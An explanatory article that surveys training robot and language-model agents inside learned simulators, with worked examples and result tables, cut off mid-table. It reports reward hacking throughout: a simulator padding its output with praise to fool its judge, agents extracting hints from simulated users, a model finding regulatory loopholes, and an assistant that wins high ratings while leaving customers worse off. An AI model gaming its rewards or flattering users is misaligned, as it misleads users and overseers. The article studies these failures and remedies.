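Many robot policies now act on camera images, so a simulator for them has to produce images. A video generator can do this if it receives the latest frames and the robot's planned actions. It predicts the frames the camera would record next, and the policy trains on those frames without moving a real robot.

These policies are usually *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output movements of the arm and gripper. Engineers first train them to imitate human demonstrations. Demonstrations rarely include mistakes, so the policy often can't recover after making one. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery, but on a real robot someone has to put the objects back after every trial.

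Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, describe the basic loop for training in a video model instead:

1. Take the first few camera frames of a real episode.
2. The policy looks at the latest frames and chooses the next eight actions.
3. The video model receives the last four frames and these actions, and generates the next eight frames.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode reaches its maximum length.
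5. A second network, the judge, examines the finished video and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
6. Update the policy to make the actions in successful videos more likely.

The update uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It runs a group of rollouts from the same starting frames and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

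Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO doesn't use a critic, so it can't produce the runaway value estimates that complicated the experiments with short rollouts. Any false reward has to come from the video model or the judge.

Zhu and colleagues tested the loop on four simulated assembly and stacking tasks. With 128 real trajectories for training the video model and judge, average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1%. A method that learned from the same trajectories without a world model reached 37.3%. On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance, successes rose from 16 to 21 out of 30 trials. In the simulated version of this task, the policy also learned to lift the square and realign it after a collision, which no demonstration had shown.

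### How false success arises

Suppose the gripper closes slightly to one side of a cup. In reality it would miss, but the video model generates frames in which the cup rises with the gripper, so the judge gives a reward of 1. *WoVR* calls such a mismatch between imagined and real outcomes *hallucination* and warns that reinforcement learning will exploit it.

A better judge doesn't solve this problem, because the error about the cup in the example is in the video, which the judge assesses correctly. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say that their judge effectively mitigates reward hacking, based on its score above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed successes with false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

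GRPO gives false successes the most weight on tasks the policy rarely completes. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group would fail in reality. If the world model shows all eight failing, every reward is 0, and Zhu and colleagues' method discards the group. If it wrongly shows one succeeding, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.6 and the other seven get −0.4. When four of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 1.

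Training data make false successes likely because most robot recordings show people completing tasks. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes how a model trained only on such recordings becomes biased towards predicting success. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that Cosmos-Predict 2, a video model from NVIDIA, often generated video of a successful grasp when the recorded gripper had narrowly missed. The policy's exploration can add to the problem when its actions are too random. *WoVR+* (2026), the successor to WoVR, reports that such actions disrupt smooth motion and make hallucinations worse.

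False successes can look convincing. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) distinguishes between a video with smooth transitions between frames and a video that is consistent with an underlying state of the world. The video of the rising cup is smooth but lacks this consistency. When a model generates a video and the robot's actions together, the video may show a finished task that the actions would not accomplish (*Achieve What You Imagined*, 2026).

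The judge can also misjudge accurate images, and exploiting that error is reward hacking rather than model exploitation. In *CriticHack* (2026), policies trained against a visual judge to open a drawer succeeded more often, but they also more often failed by acting on the wrong object. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of task completion also succeeded more often, without the increase in wrong-object failures. One published success test accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures and 73% of the real successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an assembly task where the predicted reward rose throughout training but the robot never succeeded. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 fail as judges mainly through reward hacking.

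### WoVR

WoVR (February 2026) keeps Zhu and colleagues' loop but uses a larger video model and adds three safeguards against hallucination.

The first is *first-frame anchoring*. WoVR's model always receives the real first frame of the episode along with the last four frames. A model given only its latest frames can let the scene drift, because each small change becomes the starting point for the next. During training, WoVR adds slight noise to the recent frames but keeps the first one clean, so the model learns not to rely on every detail of its own output.

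WoVR also starts some rollouts partway through a task, just before the policy tends to fail. The model then generates only a few frames before the decisive contact, so errors have less time to accumulate, as in MBPO. WoVR uses one such *keyframe* time per task, based on when the original policy usually starts to fail.

Finally, they refit the video model once during training. They first train it on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then collect 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy and refit the model before continuing.

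The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO's physics engine serves as the real environment, and the video model is the simulator that may be wrong. Each policy started with one demonstration per task, and every method could use 2,500 trajectories from the LIBERO environment for each group of ten tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
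|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO without a world model | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, where its video model had to continue from its own output for the longest time. Policies that started from the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve. They averaged 88.1% before reinforcement learning, 92.4% with WMPO and 96.0% with WoVR.

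The training curves also show signs of exploitation. Before the refit, success inside the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged, and the gap narrowed after the refit.

### What each part of WoVR contributed

The researchers removed the refitting and the keyframe starts separately on the Spatial and Object tasks.

| Version | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0 |
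| No refit, 1,500 trajectories from the original policy | 75.8 |
| No refit, 2,500 trajectories from the original policy | 77.5 |
| Refit, but no keyframe starts | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 82.5 |

Refitting on another 1,000 trajectories from the original policy added 1.7 points, while refitting on 1,000 from the improved policy added 6.7. This is good evidence that the choice of data mattered more than the amount, as the theory of refitting predicts. But 25.8 points of the total 32.5-point gain came without any refitting.

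WMPO's success rate averaged 66.6% on the same two groups, almost 11 points lower than WoVR's with the same number of trajectories and no refit. Keyframe starts added only about 3 points in tests, so much of this difference probably comes from WoVR's better video model. First-frame anchoring may be part of the reason. Without it, objects drifted or disappeared in long videos, and a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos rose from 73 to 124. However, the researchers tested how anchoring affected video quality, not how it affected a trained policy. They also didn't report how much success rates varied between training runs, so the 3-point gain from keyframe starts could be partly chance.

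The researchers ran 30 trials of each task on real robots. WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51% to 80% on a Franka Panda arm, compared with 64% for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it raised the average from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO. Success at picking up a banana improved most, from 37% to 87%, while on the drawer task WoVR succeeded in only one more trial than WMPO.

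The robot experiments didn't refit the video model, because collecting more trials would have taken too long. Instead, the model was trained on trials from policies saved at several stages of imitation training, which made different mistakes. The results show that a fixed video model can improve a policy by a large margin, but they don't test the refitting that helped in LIBERO.

### Near misses and the policy's own trials

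Liu and colleagues focused on the data from which a video model learns what failure looks like. They collected successful trajectories and near misses, in which the gripper was only slightly out of place. A near miss looks almost like a success, so the model has to learn how small differences in the actions change the outcome. The model needed about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task.

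The video model also has a built-in judge, a small extra network that predicts the reward from the model's internal representation of each frame. The two are trained together. The combined model was tested by giving it recorded actions and checking whether its video ended in the same outcome as the recording.

| Version | Right outcome, LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
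| Full model | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without the built-in judge | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Without near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |

Training the judge jointly therefore improved both the video and the reward. When Liu and colleagues used a separate vision-language model as the judge, the final policies did about 4 points worse on two LIBERO tasks.

In their real-robot experiments, they trained a policy in the model, ran it on the robot, added these trials to the model's data and repeated the process. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

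| Task | Imitation only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the first round of the cube task, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. Liu and colleagues trace this to the video model, which didn't predict the result of that movement accurately. That makes it a case of model exploitation, although they call it reward hacking. After they added the policy's own trials to the data, the model handled such movements better and the next policy pushed more precisely.

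The policy improved in reality even in the round where it exploited the model, so exploitation doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of training. Each round restarted from the same imitation-trained policy, so the second round's gain came from a better world model and not from longer policy training. But Liu and colleagues did not test adding the same number of trials from the old policy instead. Unlike WoVR's experiment, theirs can't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of which policy collected it.

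They left out LIBERO's long tasks because their videos become badly blurred after about 300 frames.

### Penalising hallucinated video

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of video model as WoVR, but without refitting it. It tries to detect where the model is wrong by training a detector to give every eight-frame clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1.

To make the training data, they feed recorded actions into the video model and compare its clip with what the camera actually recorded. Three measures compare objects and appearance, depth, and motion, and a fourth rates image quality. H is 1 minus the average of the four, after scaling. Once trained, the detector predicts H from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image, so it no longer needs a real recording. The reward for a clip then becomes

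(1 − αH) · R

where R is the judge's reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. A failure has R = 0, so the formula changes only the reward for apparent successes.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one false success with H = 0.8, three real successes with H = 0.2 and four failures. Treating each rollout as a single clip, the GRPO advantages are:

| α | Reward, false success | Reward, real success | Advantage, false success | Advantage, real success |
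|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

Training still reinforces the false success at α = 0.3, though less strongly, and discourages it at α = 1. But if the false success is the only success in its group, the penalty has no effect unless it removes the whole reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any partial reduction and the advantage stays at 2.6. The formula therefore gives the least protection on the hardest tasks, where false successes do the most damage.

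Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the detector on three groups of LIBERO tasks. After 200 training steps with α = 0.3, the success rates were:

| Tasks | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Raising α to 1 increased success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, but α = 0.3 was better for the other two groups. A designer would need real trials to learn which value works better for each group. On the Object tasks, success without the detector reached 54.2% after 120 steps and then fell, which is consistent with exploitation. With the detector, it stayed between 52% and 53%.

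The comparison also uses a weak baseline. The WoVR paper reports 76.2% on the Object tasks without a refit, while Chen and colleagues reached 49.6% in their reproduction. They attribute differences from the original results to their set-up, which has no refit and stops after 200 steps. The missing refit can't explain this gap, because neither figure includes one, so it is unclear how much the detector would add to a well-trained WoVR.

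They tested the detector separately on 50 generated clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. The detector gave a randomly chosen hallucinated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without hallucinations about 94% of the time (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others. Image quality nevertheless makes up a quarter of the score that the detector learns to predict. The test is encouraging but small, and it doesn't show how well the detector works on clips from a policy trained to get high rewards from the detector.

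The robot tests are too small to settle the matter. With each policy, a humanoid robot tried 20 times to put a tissue in a box and 20 times to put headphones on a stand. It succeeded in 27 of the 40 trials with the original policy, 29 with WoVR and 32 with HaWMPO. These differences could easily be due to chance.

HaWMPO comes closest to measuring the benefit of preventing exploitation alone, because it changes the rewards without improving the video model. It gained 2.8 points on average. WoVR's refit, which also makes the model more accurate, gained 5.0 points compared with using the same amount of data from the original policy. WoVR gained 25.8 points without refitting, so most of the improvement in these experiments seems to come from practising in a reasonably accurate simulator. The two effects can't be fully separated, because a more accurate video model also leaves fewer errors to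 exploit.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Robot episodes in these experiments last a few hundred frames, while finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds using 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game during training.

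Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts generated by the video model. As in DreamerV3, a critic estimates the rewards that would follow the end of a rollout, so the model never has to simulate a whole game.

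Several choices keep the policy close to situations in which the model has data. Every rollout starts from a recorded moment. The training loss also includes the term

0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_prior)

where π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The term penalises the new policy for often taking actions that the imitation policy would rarely take. If the new policy always chooses an action to which the copy gives a probability of 1%, the term is 0.3 · log 100, or about 1.4. For an action with a probability of 50%, it is only 0.2. Zhu and colleagues removed this kind of term from WMPO to save memory and encourage new behaviour.

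The policy update also uses only the sign of each advantage, not its size, so a model error that produces an enormous predicted reward has no more influence than one that produces a small predicted gain.

Other design choices make the video model less likely to generate false successes. The policy imitates only recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks, but the video model trains on an even sample of all the recordings, which Hafner and colleagues say avoids "optimistic generations". The video model also doesn't receive the agent's task as input. If it did, it might learn that recordings labelled "diamond" end with a diamond, and generate one regardless of the agent's actions.

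Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from offline data. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training inside its world model made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful than its own imitation policy, especially for the hardest items.

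Human players tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's video model of Minecraft, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, they completed five. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis often drew a large structure that nobody had built, an error that an agent rewarded for building could easily exploit. Dreamer 4's model avoided this error, but its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

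Dreamer 4 shows that training in a flawed video model can improve performance on a very long task even when no real trials are available to correct the model. The recordings included people completing the intermediate tasks, so the policy could improve a lot without straying far from human play. A robot with few good demonstrations would have less good behavior to stay close to. The imitation agent used for comparison lacked the whole final stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse Dreamer 4 would have done without the KL term that keeps it close to human play.

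## Language models as simulators for training agents

An agent that handles airline bookings or repairs software works mostly through text. It writes messages, calls *tools* (programs such as a flight search or a refund form), and reads the replies. A language model can therefore act as its simulator by writing those replies.

Some developers use a language model only to play the user, who has a goal such as rescheduling a flight for less than $100. Others also have it write the tools' output, or simulate the whole environment and judge whether the agent succeeded. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes how simulated users have changed from cooperative customers to vague and emotional ones.

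Training takes thousands of conversations, more than real customers would tolerate. Real tools need servers, accounts and realistic data, and some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) adds that a simulator can produce rare difficulties on demand, such as a tool that returns only part of its results.

A simulator's responses must be consistent with what has already happened. Suppose a flight has one seat left and the agent books it for a customer with $500 of credit. A real booking system records the booking, reduces the number of free seats to 0, deducts the $300 fare, and rejects further bookings. A language model has no database unless a developer supplies one, so it has to infer the remaining seats and credit from the preceding text. If it confirms the booking but later treats the seat as free, the agent can sell the seat twice. An agent rewarded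 for satisfied customers would benefit from this error in training, but the real system would reject the second booking.

### Training without the real tools

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simia, which uses one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to produce the tools' responses and assign the reward. The model's prompt contains the tools' specifications, the format of their output, one sample of a completed task and the interaction so far. After each action, o4-mini writes the tool's output or an error message. At the end, it gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which GRPO uses to update the agent.

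The researchers tested Simia on OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitated simulated examples and then practised on tasks with one application. The test tasks used two or three real applications.

| Training | Success, two applications | Success, three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
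| Then reinforcement learning with real tools | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator did better than the real tools because its error messages were more helpful. When a meeting clashed with a lunch break, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator, o4-mini, explained the clash. Here an inaccuracy in the simulator helped the agent learn. The lead is small, though. The percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so it would be about two tasks in one set and three in the other. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, reinforcement learning in the simulator added only 2 or 3 points to the score from imitation learning.

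o4-mini both simulates the consequences of the agents' actions and grades the result, so nothing in the training would reveal an exploit. The agents trained for only 64 steps, which may have been too few to find one.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* instead trains a language model specifically to simulate. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other environments. In the last stage of training, a judge model compares each predicted output with the real one. The judge's score supplies 90% of the reward, and automatic checks supply the rest.

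The simulator learned to exploit its judge by adding praise to its output, such as the claim that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded by requiring exact matches for content with only one right answer and by hiding the simulator's reasoning from the judge. The automatic checks also helped because praise can't change their results.

The team then trained agents in the simulator and tested them on real tools. For some agents, the simulator received *control instructions* that specified how to respond at each turn, for example by returning an error or withholding a result.

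| Test | Before training | Simulator alone | Simulator with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The control instructions also specified the final state that counted as success, so they both made the tasks harder and gave the simulator more definite facts to work from. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The team attributes the poor results without the instructions to a lack of such facts.

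For web search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, so the agent could not answer from memory. The agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. The simulated search results deliberately left out details, which taught the agent to open more of the pages it found.

These real-world tests do not rule out that agents gained by exploiting the simulator, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* treats them as if they do. An agent can exploit its simulator and still improve in reality, as the cube-pushing robot did.

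### How accurate the simulators are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the complete current state, the agent's action and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers. The table shows the share of calls for which each model predicted the whole state correctly.

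| Changes to the state | Samples | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22% | 50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4% | 28% |

The models were right 36–72% of the time on samples with exactly one change, but at most 4% of the time on samples with five. Accuracy rose slightly for some models at seven or more changes, because many of those samples repeat one simple change across many records. Over all 400 samples, the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%, while a simulator that never changed anything would score 25%.

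The models often replied correctly even when they got the state wrong. For four of them, 50–64% of the failures on samples with three or more changes had a perfect reply. In the booking example, the agent would read the correct confirmation while the simulator still counted the seat as free. The agent would see no error until a later action depended on the number of seats.

The test is strict in counting a wrong timestamp as a failure even when the model had no way to know the time. But it is otherwise easier than ordinary use, because the model gets a correct copy of the state each time instead of having to reconstruct it from a long conversation. The seven models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

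Specialised training helped only a little. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the others, on similar examples. It reached 45.3%, but it also failed almost completely when there were five or more changes.

The Qwen team's own benchmark is more lenient and accepts any plausible timestamp. A judge scores 2,170 predictions against real outputs for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came first with 58.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3. Web search was the hardest to simulate, with a best score of 37.8.

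### Exploiting a simulated user

Developers can avoid errors in the tools by running real ones and simulating only the user. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, did this with a real database. They wrote the business rules into the database itself, so it rejects any forbidden change. An episode succeeds only if the final database matches a target, apart from technical details such as timestamps. The agent also gets partial rewards for progress:

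reward for a step = (differences before − differences after) / differences at the start

If the database starts four records away from the target, an action that brings it to three earns 0.25. An attempt to break a rule earns a penalty.

This leaves only the user to be simulated, which the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 did in the main experiments. To test whether an agent would exploit this simulator, the researchers trained two agents from Qwen-32B, one with the simulator's temperature set to 0.1, which makes its wording highly predictable, and one with it set to 1.0.

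They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with a different simulated user, GPT-4.1. The paper presents the results as curves over the course of training:

| | User simulator at 0.1 | User simulator at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stayed high | – |
| Tests with GPT-4.1 | Retail score peaked around steps 600–700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

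A correct database check can't prevent this, because the agent's success also depends on what the user tells it. Suppose a customer wants to return two items but mentions the second only if asked. The agent might find a phrase that makes DeepSeek-V3.2, which plays the customer, recite all its instructions. The agent would then return both items, and the database check would correctly reward it. The phrase might not work on another user, and an agent that had stopped asking ordinary questions would then miss the second item.

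Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking* and suggest that the agent learned phrases that draw out extra hints or favourable replies. The curves fit that explanation well, since the agent got worse with one simulated user while staying good with the other. However, Zeng and colleagues don't identify the phrases, and GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the decline doesn't measure how the agent would do with people.

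Ha and Schmidhuber also raised the temperature as a remedy in VizDoom. The main LOGIGEN agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 and scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and the test. Part of the score may depend on the agent's familiarity with that simulated user.

Simulated users also tend to agree with the agent's mistakes, a weakness called sycophancy. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to seek the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. A database check gives no reward for approval alone, so it protects against this exploit better than it protects against agents extracting hints.

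### Loopholes in the rules and errors in the simulator

Sometimes a search finds a real flaw in the rules that the simulator represents. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B in 72 simulated regulatory settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 settings, the researchers reconstructed real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed a known loophole. The other 40 settings contain planted loopholes, and 20 of these settings take place in invented worlds.

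Qwen3 reads the regulation and the scoring rule and writes a plan. Google's Gemini-3-flash translates the plan into actions from a fixed list hidden from Qwen3. Gemini-3-flash then applies written rules for the effects of each action and computes a score. Qwen3 is not instructed to look for loopholes. When a plan exploits one, the program adds a patch to the regulation, and later plans that violate the patch get no reward.

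In the historical settings, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities later closed, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of them. With many plans sampled, the untrained model found 53.75% of the loopholes, and 84.34% of its strategies matched one.

If the regulation permits a plan and the simulator predicts its consequences correctly, the flaw is in the regulation, and exploiting that flaw is reward hacking. But Gemini might also treat a plan as including an action it doesn't, or miss a violation. A plan that scored well because of such an error would be exploiting the simulator.

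The researchers ran several checks to tell these apart. Human annotators accepted 89.8% of a sample of Gemini's translations into actions. Gemini's judgments of whether a strategy matched a historical patch agreed with people's on 93 of 100 pairs. Qwen3 could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and the researchers take this as evidence that Qwen3 wasn't exploiting patterns in the simulator's scoring.

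That last test is weak, because a policy can learn to exploit an error without being able to predict it when asked. The 89.8% is also an average, and a search may concentrate on the remaining tenth. The match with real patches is much better evidence, since the authorities closed those loopholes independently of any simulator. But the match doesn't show that Qwen3 discovered the loopholes from scratch, because its original training data may have described them.

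Strategies that match no known patch are harder to classify. After removing near-duplicates, Liu, Mou and colleagues count as novel 12.8% of the strategies in the historical settings and about a third in the others. Some may be new loopholes and others errors by Gemini, and it's impossible to tell which from the simulated scores. For example, strategies from an evolutionary search over prompts got the highest ratings for severity but low ones for feasibility, which the researchers attribute to invented details about institutions.

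### Which remedies researchers have tried

Executable environments are the most direct remedy where developers can build them. In a real database, a sold seat stays recorded as sold, although programmers can still make mistakes in the rules. The LOGIGEN experiment shows that agents can then exploit the simulated user instead.

Varying the simulated user is the counterpart of domain randomisation. Zeng and colleagues varied only the temperature, and list different language models, personalities and interruptions as future work. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a single simulated user on human conversations and 13 patterns of behaviour to make it more realistic. In eight environments, agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This is a stronger test than LOGIGEN's single change of user, but all nine were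 language models. *OdysSim* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares how often agents succeed with a simulated user and with people, which would reveal a simulator that makes tasks too easy.

Training on real next states corresponds to fitting a dynamics model. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method called RWML, in which a language model predicts what will follow an action. A second model turns the predicted and real texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the lists are close enough:

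1 − cos(E(predicted), E(real)) < threshold

and 0 otherwise. The researchers applied this to the agent itself instead of to a separate simulator, so that it would learn the consequences of its actions before learning to complete tasks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

| Training | Success, ALFWorld | Success, τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
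| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning | 87.9% | 43.7% |

When a language model judged the predictions instead, success on ALFWorld fell to 14.5% with yes-or-no scores and 3.6% with graded ones. The judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited its weaknesses. Comparing meanings was safer in these tests, but it might miss a single wrong number, such as a seat count of 1 instead of 0. The experiments don't show whether RWML would make a separate simulator harder to exploit.

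Qwen-AgentWorld provides some evidence that better separate simulators produce better agents. Agents trained in it gained 4.3 points on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital tasks, while agents trained in Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without the simulator training, gained 1.3. On a second test of such tasks, the first group gained 7.1 points and the second gained none. However, the two models differ in more than the simulator training.

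Adversarial simulation has so far been used mainly to test agents. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches for simulated users who expose an agent's weaknesses, and measures success from the state of the environment. It warns that if a judge model measured success instead, the search could exploit that model. Qwen-AgentWorld's control instructions add difficult conditions to training, but developers specify them in advance, whereas RAMBO's model adapts to the policy.

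None of these studies penalises an agent where several simulators disagree, as ensemble-based methods do, or starts short simulated episodes from recorded states. They don't refit the simulator to real interactions with the improved agent either, although *CoMAP* trains a world model and a language-model agent together. LOGIGEN's main training switched off the KL penalty, which Dreamer 4 kept. Without this penalty, an agent is freer to drift towards phrases that work on only one simulated user.

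## How exploitation corrupts training and how it is detected

An exploit starts by chance, such as when the maze robot first walks through the faulty wall and reaches a false reward. The learning algorithm credits every action in that rollout, including the move into the wall, so more rollouts in the next batch go through the wall.

### From a false transition to a habit

A simple update rule shows how quickly this can happen. After each batch, the program changes the probability p of each route according to its simulated return R:

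p_new ∝ p · e^(2R)

It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Each update multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut rather than the corridor by e^(2 × (0.729 − 0.314)), or about 2.3. Suppose the robot at first takes the shortcut in 1% of its rollouts and the corridor in the rest.

| Updates | Rollouts through the wall | Average return in the simulator | Average return in the real maze |
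|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.72 | 0.01 |

As the robot takes the shortcut more often, more of its training data come from the faulty part of the simulator. By the tenth update, the robot has almost stopped using the corridor, where the simulator is accurate.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed a similar narrowing, although the fault was in the reward rather than the transitions. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games in which the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models settle on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. Larger models and prompts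 to explore did not solve the problem.

The error from a false transition can also spread through a critic. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, propose that the harm comes from updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states. They instead run the model backwards from a real state to predict which earlier states could have led there, and update the values of those simulated states. If the model invents an impossible state, only that state gets a wrong value. Their experiments support the idea, but it wouldn't help in the maze. From the square behind the wall, the faulty model would predict the square in front of the wall as an earlier state, and the update would raise that real square's value.

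A language-model agent reads each result before choosing its next action, so a false result can change its behaviour before any weights change. The agent that received ten points for a failed attempt to dance immediately concluded that amusing actions earn points. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* also describes a simulated reply that began by describing the game and ended with an answer in the agent's own format, so the text no longer separated what had happened from what the agent had decided.

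### Planning and training

A planner that replans at every step also heads for the wall while the hole is there, but it doesn't learn a habit. Once an engineer repairs the simulator, the planner takes the corridor at its next decision.

A trained policy no longer uses the simulator, so the same repair doesn't change the policy's behavior until someone retrains it. In the example, the policy learns the shortcut in ten updates but needs 14 in the repaired simulator to bring its use of the shortcut back below 1%. Unlearning is slower because the corridor's lead in the repaired simulator is 0.314, smaller than the shortcut's false lead of 0.415 before the repair.

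Many planners also have learned parts that can store an exploit. In *Dream-MPC*, a policy network proposes five sequences of actions, the planner adjusts each one once, and a critic estimates the return beyond the last simulated step. With a three-step horizon, each decision takes 15 calls to the dynamics model, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner it replaces. The paper suggests that staying close to the policy's proposals makes the planner less likely to query the model on unfamiliar actions. But if the critic has learned a false value, repairing the dynamics model will not remove it.

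### Training on simulated consequences

The argument for training an agent on simulated consequences is that an action's results are better evidence of its worth than a first impression. Such training works only if the simulated return rises and falls with the real one. In the maze, the simulated return more than doubled while the real return fell almost to zero. Exploitation inflates the score that is supposed to show whether a behaviour has good effects, so a designer who sees only that score has no reason to stop training.

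*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People who rate a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation have to predict whether they will be happy with the purchase, so the assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

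Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and chooses one of three products or none. An evaluator compares the assistants' service only after a world model has simulated the outcome, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed. In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the evaluator and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

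They measured the customer's real utility from a table of product features. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. These are the results for a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Real utility |
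|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
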